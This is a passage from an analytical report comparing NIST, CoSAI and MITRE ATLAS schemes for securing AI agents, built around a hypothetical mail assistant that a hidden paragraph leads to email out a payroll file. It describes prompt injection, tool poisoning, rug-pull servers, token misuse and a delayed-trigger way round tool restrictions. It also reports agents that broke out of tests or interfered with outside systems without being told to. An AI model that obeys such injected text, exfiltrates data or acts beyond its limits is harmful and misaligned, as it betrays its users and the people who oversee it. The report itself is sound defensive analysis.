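The control overlays are closer to something an auditor could use. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies must apply to their systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. The catalogue already includes least privilege, a control that limits a program to the access it needs. An overlay for agents could specify how to apply this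 control to an assistant that needs a whole mailbox one day and a single folder the next. Most security teams know the catalogue, so they would have less to learn than with a new framework.

By early December 2026 the work stood as follows.

| Work | What NIST had produced | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Attack taxonomy | A final edition in March 2025 and a draft on agents in November 2026 | The final version of the draft, after comments close on 18 December |
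| Request for information | Five groups of questions in January 2026, with a deadline of 9 March for answers | Its purpose is to inform later guidelines and evaluations |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | A programme of work, launched in February 2026 | The standards themselves, with industry in the lead |
| Identity and authorisation | A concept paper, with comments due by 2 April 2026 | A possible demonstration project |
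| Control overlays | A proposal in August 2025 | Overlays are useful to an auditor only once their controls are settled |
| Practices for incidents with agents | Version 1.0, with two other agencies, in October 2026 | Several topics for future work, including severity scores |

### The document on rogue agents

The NIST document in the last row of the table has attracted the most recent criticism. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece from 3 December, complains that NIST's "playbook" leaves victims dangerously exposed. The playbook is almost certainly *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure. Townsend (2026) used the same phrase for this document in October, in *US Agencies Detail Incident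 Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

It contains ten voluntary practices, written mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices follow an incident from beginning to end:

- Before anything happens, the developer builds technical controls and trains its staff.
- To detect trouble, it monitors the agents and makes sure that the monitors themselves work.
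- When something goes wrong, it preserves the evidence and shuts the activity down.
- It checks and strengthens containment before it lets the agents resume.
- Afterwards it coordinates with the people affected, notifies the government and shares information publicly.

Under the advice on technical controls, developers should give agents only the access a task needs, restrict their network connections to an approved list where possible, and prefer single-use infrastructure. They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls this advice the most detailed federal cybersecurity guidance so far on sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test models.

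The agencies define a "control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or security measures. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. According to a footnote, prompt injection can't be the primary cause of a control incident, because an agent that obeys injected text has been instructed. The agencies define a near miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

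Priya's case therefore belongs in the taxonomy but does not meet the definition of a control incident. An agent that breaks out of a test without anyone's encouragement meets that definition but falls outside the taxonomy. The division is sensible in principle, because stopping an attacker and correcting a model's behaviour are different jobs, but it is harder to apply just after an incident. At first Priya's company would know only that its assistant had sent the payroll file to an unknown address. Someone would have to recover the white paragraph and the log of tool requests to learn whether anyone had told it to, and by then the company would already have chosen which procedure to follow.

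Parnes's complaint has some force, because victims are not among the document's intended readers. A company that finds somebody else's agent in its network is neither training nor testing that agent. The agencies do tell developers to set up a channel for reports from affected third parties and to coordinate with those parties after an incident. But everything in the document is voluntary, so a victim cannot make developers do either.

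### What a voluntary document can do

According to a footnote in NIST's 2025 taxonomy, the document creates no legal standard, requirement or defence. Nobody can fine Priya's employer for ignoring it. If her colleagues sued over their leaked salaries, the company could not rely on the document as a defence, although a court might still consider what the company had done to protect the file.

Such documents take effect when other people decide to use or require them. Pillsbury says that NIST's frameworks frequently influence what financial supervisors expect and buyers demand, and that many organisations already build their AI governance around one of them, the AI Risk Management Framework. The firm sells advice to such organisations, so it has a reason to tell them that engaging early is worthwhile. Still, other people's decisions can give NIST's documents force: its control catalogue binds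 federal agencies because the government requires them to use it.

A buyer can use the taxonomy in the same way. In its next tender, Priya's employer could ask suppliers how their assistants perform against NISTAML.015 when the attacker controls incoming mail. The identifier specifies the class of attack, so a supplier couldn't answer with results for jailbreaks. The employer would still have to decide how many attempts to require and what failure rate to accept, because NIST doesn't recommend how much risk to tolerate.

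Apostol Vassilev of NIST, who co-wrote the taxonomy, said in a presentation on the 2025 edition that the index would make precise references possible and help industry build products that check compliance. He also called the taxonomy "the standard", though it sets no requirements. A product could check whether a company has tested its agents against every attack in the index, but it couldn't certify that the agents are secure.

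None of this obliges a supplier to tell its customers about an attack, or a victim to tell anyone at all.

### Is NIST too slow?

Critics could use the dates to argue that NIST moves too slowly. NIST says it published the first final edition of the taxonomy in January 2024. The second came fourteen months later, and the draft with an index for agents came another twenty months after that. OWASP had published its first list of threats to agents in February 2025, so names for attacks on agents were available from OWASP 21 months before NIST's draft. Meanwhile, research moves quickly. The 2025 edition mentions more than 11,354 papers on the subject since 2021, a count that was already eight months old when the edition came out.

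Security practitioners had complained more directly to NIST that there was plenty of work on AI and cybersecurity but "no consistent taxonomy", according to slides from a January 2026 workshop (NIST, 2026). NIST's own taxonomy was two years old by then. The practitioners may not have known of it, or they may have known of several taxonomies and been unable to reconcile them. Faster publication would not solve either problem and might make the second worse.

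In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. If defenders have to keep updating their protections, they can't rely mainly on a guide that changes only every year or two.

A slower process has an advantage, because names are only useful if they keep their meaning. If NISTAML.015 meant something different every quarter, nobody could match a report from spring with one from autumn. OWASP has moved faster, and as a result has two conflicting descriptions of threat T7 and incidents that appear under different headings in different documents. Care does not guarantee consistency either, since model poisoning has three numbers. But a slow process with public comments gives a regulator or a large buyer some assurance that a list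 does not merely reflect what one group of vendors wants to sell.

The delay matters rather little for the names of attacks. The term "indirect prompt injection" described Priya's email as well in March 2025 as it does now, and the new index will make that description more precise without contradicting it.

The delay does more harm when the advice is about controls. Companies were buying assistants throughout 2026 and had to decide what identity to give them, which tools to connect and when the assistants should ask a person for approval. Early in the year, NIST offered them only a concept paper on identity. NIST could move faster by following the example of the October practices, which the three agencies issued as Version 1.0, saying they expected new technical solutions to change the details. It could issue a short overlay for mail assistants in the same way and correct it as companies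 reported problems.

Staffing may also affect the pace. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISI to work under the White House's science and cybersecurity chiefs. The move could speed up decisions or take experienced people away from the slow work of drafting.

New editions of the taxonomy could not be published fast enough to keep up with the attacks themselves. A criminal can reword the white paragraph in a minute and send it to a thousand companies the same day, while even a quick public consultation takes weeks.

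## The CoSAI Risk Map and its catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol

The companies that build agents can change them much faster than a standards agency can revise a taxonomy, and many of those companies belong to CoSAI. The coalition launched in July 2024 and had more than 45 partner organisations by April 2026, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon, Anthropic and IBM, according to Srinivasan and Rao (2026), who chair its technical steering committee. CoSAI publishes a general map of risks to AI systems and a more detailed catalogue of threats to MCP. In 2026 it added guidance on who is responsible when an AI system fails and on how to confine agents.

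### Who pays and who writes

CoSAI is a project of OASIS Open, a non-profit consortium that develops standards and open-source software. CoSAI's papers are guidance, and can become OASIS standards only if the project's sponsors submit them to a separate approval process.

*Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024), Google's post announcing the coalition, listed three areas of work. CoSAI now has four workstreams. One deals with the supply chain of AI systems, for example by signing models so that buyers can check where they came from. Another helps defenders decide which protections to invest in, and a third develops risk lists, controls and checklists for governance. The fourth works on secure designs for agents and wrote the paper on MCP.

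Premier sponsors pay $70,000 a year, and general sponsors pay $2,600 to $31,500 depending on their size, according to CoSAI. Sponsors help choose the technical steering committee, which reports to a governing board. OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2021) give every sponsor that wants one a vote on a governing board, and reserve at least one more vote for an expert from the contributors.

Anyone can join a workstream for free, but nearly all the named contributors to the MCP paper work for technology companies such as Google, Anthropic, IBM, Cisco and Dell. None lists a university or government agency as an employer.

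### The Risk Map

Google donated the Risk Map to CoSAI in September 2025, along with other data from its Secure AI Framework, according to OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). For each risk, Google's *SAIF Risk Map* showed where in a system the risk is introduced, where it is exposed and where someone can mitigate it. For example, weak security in the systems that store or run a model introduces the risk of model theft, and hardening those systems mitigates it. Google divided those who could mitigate risks into only two groups, the creators of models and the organisations that use them.

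CoSAI has kept the idea and expanded it. The map now has four linked lists: components, risks, controls and "personas" (roles such as model provider or application developer). The components are grouped into data, infrastructure, model and application. Each control links to the risks it reduces, the components it protects and the personas who must implement it.

One control is adversarial training and testing, which makes a model more resistant to malicious input. CoSAI links it to five risks, including prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive data, and to one component, the model. It assigns the control to the model provider and the application developer. The entry also lists three countermeasures in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Priya's employer is neither a model provider nor an application developer, so her security officer would learn from this entry to ask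 the suppliers what testing they had done. OWASP's ten categories would have given her a name for the attack, but they don't assign responsibility for this defence.

Until October 2025, the map showed agents as a single box labelled "Agent/Plugins". CoSAI then split the box into parts, including the model's reasoning, its memory, outside tools, and the handling of input and output. With the new version, the officer can trace the white paragraph from the mail tool to the model's plan and then to a request to send a file, and see that someone could have stopped it at each of these points.

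CoSAI also publishes the lists as structured data that compliance software can load. It automatically checks that the links agree with one another, but those checks can't establish that a control works. The links to other frameworks are also incomplete. CoSAI (2025) described its first set, which covered 15 risks and eight controls, as "best-effort" research. The map's introduction lists seven roles, or personas, while CoSAI's later responsibility framework lists eight and one passage still uses Google's original two, so a company that uses the map to assign work should check which version its suppliers are using.

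### What MCP does, and twelve ways it can fail

The Risk Map covers every kind of AI system, while CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) covers only the connection between an agent and its tools.

Under MCP, the AI application runs one or more clients, each connected to a server that offers tools or data. Suppose Priya's assistant has one server for her mailbox, one for the company drive and one for tracking deliveries. When a client connects, it can request a list of the server's tools, with each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The application gives this list to the model so that the model can choose which tool to use. The model therefore reads text from the delivery server's owner before Priya asks about a delivery.

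CoSAI's governing board approved the paper on 8 January 2026. It groups the threats into twelve categories:

| Category | What goes wrong | A threat in the category |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Improper authentication and identity management | A server can't tell who is really making a request | Identity spoofing |
| T2 Missing or improper access control | A user or agent can do more than it should | Excessive permissions |
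| T3 Input validation and sanitisation failures | A server passes unsafe input to a command line, database or file system | Command injection |
| T4 Data/control boundary distinction failure | The model treats data as instructions | Tool poisoning |
| T5 Inadequate data protection and confidentiality controls | Private data or passwords are left exposed | Data exfiltration |
| T6 Missing integrity and verification controls | Nobody can check that a server or tool is genuine and unaltered | Servers with lookalike names |
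| T7 Session and transport security failures | An attacker intercepts or takes over a connection | Man-in-the-middle attack |
| T8 Network binding and isolation failures | A server is open to networks that shouldn't reach it | Unauthorised "shadow" servers |
| T9 Trust boundary and privilege design failures | Designers rely on the model, or on a tired user, to catch dangerous requests | Approval fatigue |
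| T10 Resource management and rate limiting absence | An attacker overloads the system or runs up its bills | "Denial of wallet" |
| T11 Supply chain and lifecycle security failures | A company installs a malicious server or forgets an old one | Supply chain compromise |
| T12 Insufficient logging, monitoring and auditability | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent did | Invisible agent activity |

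CoSAI advertises "almost forty" threats, but the numbered list ends at 34. Some threats also appear in several categories. Shadow servers, for example, are in T6, T8 and T11.

If the assistant fetched the stranger's email through an MCP server, the attack on Priya belongs in T4, but it is less clear which threat within T4 it is. "Resource content poisoning" means hidden instructions in data that a server retrieves. CoSAI distinguishes this from prompt injection, which it says comes from the user, yet CoSAI's definition of prompt injection also includes instructions hidden in retrieved data. Two analysts would probably both choose T4 but could easily give the attack different threat numbers within it.

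### A poisoned tool description

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions to the model in a tool's description. The delivery server might offer a tool called "track parcel", with a description that also tells the model to include the text of the user's latest emails in every tracking request. When Priya tracks a parcel, she sees its location, but the server's owner also receives her emails.

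Ordinary software has no close equivalent, because a program doesn't obey the documentation of the programs it uses. A language model has to read a tool's description to know when to use it, so a sentence in that description can also act as a command. The attacker doesn't need to send Priya anything. In a related threat, full schema poisoning, the attacker changes the formal definition of the tool's inputs and outputs, for example by adding a hidden input or a harmful default value. The altered definition can look legitimate to monitoring software.

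CoSAI tells developers to treat everything from a server as untrusted, including tool definitions, and to check it for injected instructions. It also wants companies to keep a list of approved servers, with a documented security review for each, and to verify digital signatures before installing a server.

The list of approved servers probably helps most here, because the detectors have to recognise wording that an attacker can change. A signature shows who published a server and that nobody has altered it since. It does not protect against a dishonest publisher, a limit that Srinivasan and Rao acknowledge for signed AI models.

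### A server that changes after approval

A server can become malicious even after a company has reviewed it properly. In a "rug pull", the server's owner, or someone who has taken it over, replaces harmless code with a malicious version once customers trust the server.

CoSAI classes this as a conventional threat, and attackers have used software updates this way before. MCP adds to the problem because a server can offer new tools that nobody at the customer has vetted, and if it runs on a supplier's machines, this can happen without the customer installing anything. The delivery server could pass its review in March and return a different description of "track parcel" in April.

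For servers that a company installs itself, CoSAI recommends pinning each component to a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of its exact contents, so that a changed component fails the check. It also recommends regular re-certification of approved servers, and remote attestation, in which special hardware provides evidence of what program a server is running. For a hosted server, the customer has no package to fingerprint and would need the supplier to offer attestation. More simply, the client could keep a fingerprint of the approved tool descriptions and ask for approval again when one changes. This would catch the new "track parcel" description, but not new code behind an unchanged description.

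This threat also doesn't fit the categories very well. The main table lists update attacks under T8, network isolation, while the appendix gives the rug pull as an example of T6, missing integrity checks. T6 fits better, since the customer's problem is not knowing that the server has changed.

### A server that lends out someone else's authority

Priya's assistant was a confused deputy because it used her permissions on behalf of a stranger. An MCP server can become one too, even if nobody has fooled the model.

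Many servers reach other services through OAuth, which lets a program act for a user by presenting a token instead of the user's password. A hosted server may handle tokens for hundreds of users. If it doesn't properly check which user a request belongs to, an attacker can manipulate it into opening another user's files with that user's token, without having to steal the token.

CoSAI's *After RSAC 2026* (2026) identifies a closely related fault as the most common mistake in working MCP systems. A server receives a user's token and passes it on to the next service, which can't tell whether the token came from the user or from some program along the way. CoSAI recommends that the server instead exchange the token for a new one limited to one operation. CoSAI's later paper on agent identity adds that the new token should name both the user and the program acting for the user, and that permissions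 may only narrow from one step to the next.

The tokens should also expire quickly. Srinivasan and Rao recount that in August 2025, attackers stole tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them for ten days to search the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations. The stolen tokens had no expiry date or scope limits, and the searches looked like the chatbot's normal work.

Narrow tokens would also have protected Priya. The assistant needs to read her mailbox to summarise unread mail, and a token limited to that would not have let it open the payroll file or send it anywhere. But something other than the model has to set the limits before the assistant reads any mail. If the model could request a broader token halfway through the task, an instruction in the white paragraph could make it do so.

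### Old faults in a new protocol

CoSAI counts only seven of the 34 threats as specific to MCP, including tool poisoning. Another eight, including the confused deputy, are known threats that take a different form in MCP or do more damage there. The remaining 19 are conventional threats, including stolen passwords, forged web requests, servers that accept input of any size, and file paths that lead outside the permitted folder. Web developers knew nearly all of these before language models existed, and the usual remedies still apply.

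This division is perhaps the most useful part of the catalogue, because a company can use it to see which problems its existing security team can handle. Some placements are debatable. For example, the catalogue classes lookalike names as specific to MCP, although attackers have long used them to trick people into installing the wrong software package.

The incidents in the paper suggest that the old faults cause much of the damage. One was a WordPress plugin flaw that affected more than 100,000 sites and let attackers raise their own privileges. In another, poor separation between customers at the software company Asana exposed data across up to 1,000 organisations. CoSAI later wrote that neither was sophisticated and that both followed from neglecting access rules the industry has known for decades. A third case, demonstrated by researchers, combined old and new faults. Text in a support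 ticket caused a coding assistant to reveal private database tables. This was possible only because the assistant had far more access to the database than it needed.

The US National Security Agency takes a similar view of one large group of these faults. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) places the running of unauthorised code through MCP under several existing entries in CWE, the general list of software weaknesses.

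### Who has to fix it

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, published in May 2026, divides the work among the companies involved, which none of the threat lists does in any detail. It has five layers: the business that uses the AI, the information the AI works on, the application, the platform and the model provider. Under the framework, each activity should have exactly one accountable party.

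CoSAI works through a prompt injection that makes a chatbot leak personal data. The same reasoning applies to Priya's assistant:

- The model provider answers for how susceptible the model is to injected text, and for documenting that weakness.
- The platform provider answers for isolating customers from one another, which was not the problem here.
- The application developer answers for the filters and access controls that should have kept the payroll file out of reach.
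- Priya's employer answers for having marked the file as confidential, for deciding what the assistant could open, and for having a plan for incidents.

The list would have saved the company some time, because each supplier could otherwise have blamed another. But it divides responsibility less clearly for agents than the rule implies. The provider of the agent framework has primary responsibility for safety controls on tool use, and the application developer has a "supporting" responsibility. These are often different companies, and they could still argue over which should have stopped the email. According to CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), responsibility moves from users towards developers and platform providers as agents become more autonomous.

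The framework doesn't specify who pays for the damage. In 2024 Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, was a separate entity, and lost. A company can reduce the uncertainty about who pays by writing the division of work into its contracts. Contracts also matter for sharing information about attacks. CoSAI makes model providers responsible for publishing vulnerability disclosures and users responsible for reporting anomalies, but both duties are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them.

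### Confining the agent

In August 2026 CoSAI (2026) advised companies to treat an agent as an insider threat, like a staff member with real access who might do harm. The advice followed several incidents that summer in which agents had interfered with outside systems without being told to. CoSAI stresses that the comparison is about an agent's access, not its intentions.

The MCP paper had already recommended sandboxes for servers that run commands or open files. The August guidance applies the same idea to the agent, but more strictly: the operating system should enforce the limits, because an agent may ignore or work around written instructions. The sandbox should also control every outgoing connection, including the one to the model, and raise an alarm when it blocks something. CoSAI wants developers to test these controls before each run and to keep logs where the agent can't alter them.

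A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but not what it does with the things it is supposed to reach. CoSAI gives the example of a booking assistant that used its legitimate access to cancel a stranger's place at a gym. Priya's case is similar because her assistant needed the mailbox and the drive for its normal work. Even with a very good sandbox, the company could have lost the payroll file unless it had also restricted which files the assistant could send and to whom.

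### When the makers define the risks

Anthropic developed MCP, pays to sponsor CoSAI and supplied one of the three editors of the MCP paper. The other two came from Google and Nvidia. Anthropic's involvement gives the paper an advantage, because its writers know how the protocol works and can get it changed. CoSAI wrote the paper with the people who maintain MCP, partly to recommend improvements to the protocol.

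It also creates a conflict of interest. A company has reason to blame its product's failures on customers. CoSAI shows some sign of this when it says that detailed authorisation checks are up to whoever implements MCP, because the protocol doesn't provide them. The MCP paper also lists many things that organisations "must" do. One is to run servers and clients in trusted execution environments, a hardware protection that Intel sells, and an Intel employee helped lead the workstream. The protection is real, but it wouldn't stop a poisoned description written by a server's own publisher, and it seems a lot to ask of a small manufacturer.

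Some of the evidence points the other way. CoSAI calls the trust that MCP places between clients and servers a "fundamental architectural flaw", wording that a company protecting its product would normally avoid. In August it also acknowledged that the leading AI developers were still only planning several of the controls it recommends. The NSA, which has no product to sell, also puts much of the burden on careful implementation, though it asks for clearer protocol specifications too.

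Outsiders now have somewhat more say because OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance joined the technical steering committee in 2026. Companies that cooperate in one coalition don't necessarily cooperate in others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in CoSAI but were absent at launch from the Nvidia-led alliance behind the SAFE reporting proposal (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*).

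The stronger criticism may be that CoSAI's members have provided so little evidence from their own systems. Companies that run agents for millions of people presumably see attacks that nobody else does, yet the three incidents in the MCP paper were all already public, and the paper links to the original reports. The members contributed valuable expertise but not their records of attacks.

### A catalogue with a short life

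The MCP catalogue is more precise than OWASP's list or NIST's taxonomy, and it will go out of date sooner. CoSAI analysed the June and November 2025 versions of the protocol. The November version added a built-in way to define a permission's scope, so the complaint that MCP lacks detailed access control was already slightly out of date when the paper came out. By July 2026 CoSAI (2026) had announced a second version of its guidance.

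Attackers can also avoid the protocol. Many agents now load "skills", which are files of instructions that may come with scripts. Srinivasan and Rao warn that a malicious skill can run commands without going through MCP, so a company could apply every control in the paper and still miss it.

The twelve categories should last longer than the numbered threats, because any protocol that connects agents to tools will need to identify users, check servers and keep logs. The numbers and the controls will change with the protocol. Anyone who cites a CoSAI threat number in an incident report should therefore also record the catalogue's version and the version of MCP that was running.

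## MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue built from observed attacks

Priya's security officer could use the OWASP, NIST and CoSAI lists to name the theft and work out who should have prevented it, but would learn little from them about how attackers carry out such a theft. MITRE ATLAS is more useful for that because MITRE, the non-profit that maintains CWE, organises it by what attackers do and includes case studies of real attacks. This makes it the closest of the four schemes to a public record of attack techniques. MITRE also runs a programme through which companies can report AI incidents confidentially.

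### A grid borrowed from ATT&CK

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) dates from October 2020. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its much larger catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). ATLAS had 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques in August 2026, according to Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS*.

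Both catalogues are grids with a column for each tactic. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting in (Initial Access) or getting data out (Exfiltration). Each column lists techniques for achieving that goal, and one technique can appear in several columns. For example, an attacker who makes an agent use its tools may be trying to run code, gain higher permissions or reach another system.

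Fourteen of the 16 tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK, according to the July 2026 data file from MITRE (2026). The other two are specific to AI. In AI Model Access, the attacker gains access to the model, which may only require using a product that contains it. In AI Attack Staging, the attacker prepares an attack on a particular model, for instance by training a copy to practise on. Security teams that already use ATT&CK therefore have little new vocabulary to learn. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) explains that they can also load both catalogues into the same software, because MITRE publishes them in STIX, a standard format for threat information.

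ATLAS also has 37 mitigations. MITRE links each one to the techniques it counters and explains in a sentence how it helps. The case studies record who attacked what and when, and whether the event was an incident or an exercise staged by researchers.

### What counts as evidence

ATLAS covers techniques "observed in real-world attacks and realistic demonstrations", according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems* (2024). The Center is a privately funded research organisation that does much of MITRE's work on ATLAS. Since September 2025 MITRE has also graded the evidence for each technique, using three levels defined in MITRE's *Updates* (2025):

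- "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in academic or other research.
- "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system.
- "Realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The rule is looser than the Center's description because the lowest grade includes techniques that have worked only in research. The rule still excludes purely hypothetical techniques.

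The case studies lean towards exercises too. Of the 15 with the lowest numbers, 11 are exercises and four are incidents. In one serious incident, two people in China fooled a tax office's facial recognition system and fraudulently collected $77 million. In another of the four, the "actor" is a group of researchers who found that the facial recognition company Clearview AI had left its source code open to anyone who registered an account.

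Three of the early exercises, two by Microsoft and one by MITRE, cite no outside publication, so some of this material probably came directly from the people who did the work. That is more than CoSAI's members contributed to the MCP paper. But Microsoft ran both of its exercises on its own systems, and MITRE identifies the target of one only as an internal Azure service.

### Techniques against agents since autumn 2025

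ATLAS had little on agents until September 2025, when MITRE worked with the security company Zenity on new techniques. MITRE lists 15 additions in that release, while Zenity counts 14 from the collaboration. They include poisoning an agent's memory, reading passwords from its configuration files and asking it which tools it has. At that point ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, so the total grew by more than half in under a year.

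Many of the new entries apply to chatbots as well as agents. MITRE marks 21 of the techniques and sub-techniques numbered AML.T0080 or higher as applying only to agents.

| Entry created | Entries for agents alone | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 8 | Finding out an agent's tools and data sources, changing its settings, stealing data through its tools |
| November 2025 | 4 | Poisoning data that a tool reads, baiting agents that browse the web, destroying data or collecting passwords through tools |
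| January 2026 | 2 | Launching an agent inside the victim's network, using the victim's own agent to relay commands |
| March 2026 | 3 | Poisoned tools, taking over a computer through an agent that runs on it, finding exploitable paths in an agent's code |
| July 2026 | 4 | Three kinds of tool poisoning, publishing poisoned tools |

MITRE grades 13 of the 21 as "Demonstrated", two as "Feasible" and six as "Realized", meaning that real attackers have used them. Three of those six involve poisoned tools, which may partly be because poisoned tools are easier to find. They often sit in a public registry, where any researcher can download and examine them, whereas the white paragraph sat in Priya's private mailbox. The grades therefore show which attacks have become public and are a poor guide to which are common.

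### One technique from definition to mitigation

AML.T0086, "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", which MITRE created on 30 September 2025, is the entry that best fits the last step of the theft. In this technique, an attacker uses an agent's tools to send sensitive information to a place the attacker controls, as part of an action that looks legitimate. The tool might send an email, edit a document or update a customer record. It can be an ordinary tool that the agent misuses after a prompt injection, or it can itself be malicious.

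PromptRiskDB, a site that reproduces ATLAS data, includes the case study "Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio". In this June 2025 exercise, Zenity researchers used prompt injection against a customer service agent to show how an organisation's data could leak.

MITRE grades AML.T0086 as "Realized", but the entry doesn't identify the incident behind the grade. One candidate is postmark-mcp, a backdoored MCP package that stole its users' emails. MITRE cites it under a related technique. In that kind of attack, the tool's own code steals the data, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the model. If the grade is based on such a case, it doesn't show that criminals have succeeded with an email like the one Priya received.

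The entry has no section on detection. The closest it comes is a mitigation, AML.M0024, which advises companies to log an agent's tool use so that they can spot malicious calls. In Priya's log, the officer would find a request for a summary, followed immediately by a search for the payroll file and an email to an unknown address. The company would have to build an automatic alarm for that pattern itself. ATT&CK offers much more help with this, with 703 detection strategies for company networks.

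MITRE also links AML.T0086 to a mitigation that restricts the permissions of privileged agents. A companion entry on agents that act for a single person fits Priya's assistant better. Under one of its rules, the agent should have no permission its user lacks, but the assistant was already following that rule when it sent the file. Its other recommendation, granting only the access a task needs, would have helped more.

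A third mitigation, AML.M0030, would probably have stopped the theft. It limits tool use, or requires the user's confirmation, once untrusted text has reached the model. ATLAS also lists a way round it, AML.T0094, in which an attacker tells the agent to wait for a later message or keyword before acting, because some products lift the restriction after the current turn. The stranger could have used the white paragraph to tell the assistant to do nothing until Priya's next request. A defender who reads both entries would know to keep the restriction in place for as long as the untrusted text remains in the conversation.

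The whole attack takes four entries:

1. The stranger gets instructions into the mailbox (AML.T0093, prompt infiltration through a public-facing application).
2. The model follows them (AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection).
3. The assistant fetches the payroll file (AML.T0085.001, collecting data through an agent's tools).
4. The assistant emails it out (AML.T0086).

OWASP's analysts would have to choose among three headings for this case, or count it three times. The overlap is less of a problem in ATLAS because the entries are steps in one attack. The first step could also be classified as AML.T0099, poisoning the data that an agent's tool reads. MITRE revised that entry in July 2026 to explain how it differs from similar ones, and accepts that both entries can apply to the same email.

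An ATLAS technique is still more general than a repeatable attack. Most entries contain nothing the officer could search for, though a few come close. For example, the entry on hidden data leaks in chat replies includes a sample image link with private data in its address, which a defender could use to write a filter.

### Reporting an incident in confidence

MITRE opened its AI Incident Sharing site in September 2024 to collect reports of particular attacks and accidents. Anyone can submit a report, according to MITRE (2024). MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a "trusted community", whose members receive anonymised data on incidents. Priya's employer could report the theft and, if MITRE accepted it as a member, receive data on other companies' incidents.

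The reports follow the STIX format so members' software can read them. Colter and colleagues say the useful details are the AI components affected, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the attack was detected. They describe the shared data as "appropriately sanitized", but neither they nor MITRE's announcement explains which identifying details are removed or who removes them. Other customers need the product's name to tell whether they are exposed, but if a report also includes a few facts about a small manufacturer in a particular trade, a competitor might guess the victim.

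The public sees less than the members do, whereas everyone can read CVE records. The programme is therefore probably closer to ASIAS, a database through which the aviation industry shares safety data, than to CVE, with which MITRE compares it. The public may benefit later, because the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) planned to turn real-world observations into updates to ATLAS. A technique first reported confidentially could then appear in the public catalogue.

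MITRE does not appear to have published how many reports it has received or how many organisations belong to the community. Faster incident sharing was one of the Center's four aims for 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reviews that phase of work and lists more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. It also announces a first "rapid response report" on emerging incidents, but gives no count of confidential reports and doesn't mention the sharing site. Perhaps few companies used the site. A total would identify nobody, so confidentiality is a weak reason for withholding it.

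The 16 organisations that contributed to that phase include JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Siemens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among them and were not collaborators at the 2024 launch, but they can submit reports like anyone else.

### Groups of agents and the delay before an entry

Because ATLAS catalogues documented attacks, it will always be somewhat behind the attackers. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compares it with other schemes and gives it a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools, where NIST and OWASP each get "Partial". ATLAS gets "Partial" for its coverage of the AI life cycle. Cisco's own framework gets "Yes" in all seven rows, so readers may want to check the ratings against the entries.

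Cisco's "No" on tools is hard to defend, because ATLAS had included techniques for stealing data through agents' tools since September 2025 and the report came out that December. Cisco has a better case on groups of agents. A few entries touch on the subject, such as one on malicious changes to a configuration file that several agents share. But none of the 21 entries that apply only to agents is about forged messages between agents, which have their own category in OWASP's Top 10.

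*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) found a wider gap when it compared 16 frameworks, including ATLAS, with a list of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. No framework covered most of the threats in any of the list's nine categories. One threat on the list is an attacker who submits a dangerous request on a Friday, knowing that the system will approve it automatically if no reviewer answers within two hours.

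That attack is plausible, but it also shows why MITRE might want evidence first. Nguyen and colleagues used a generative model to produce about 1,700 candidate threats, and an expert in agent systems did the initial review. A catalogue of documented attacks would score badly against such a list even if it included every one. A security officer with limited time is also better off starting with what attackers have done. MITRE's rule doesn't exclude new ideas for long, because MITRE accepts convincing demonstrations. Anyone who made the Friday attack work on a realistic system could propose an entry.

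MITRE adds attack techniques fairly quickly once they are public. On 3 November 2025, Microsoft described malware that received its commands through an OpenAI service, and MITRE created an entry for the technique on 24 December. In January 2026, CoSAI's board approved its catalogue, which included tool poisoning and rug pulls, and MITRE added both at the end of March. Since then MITRE has moved to monthly releases.

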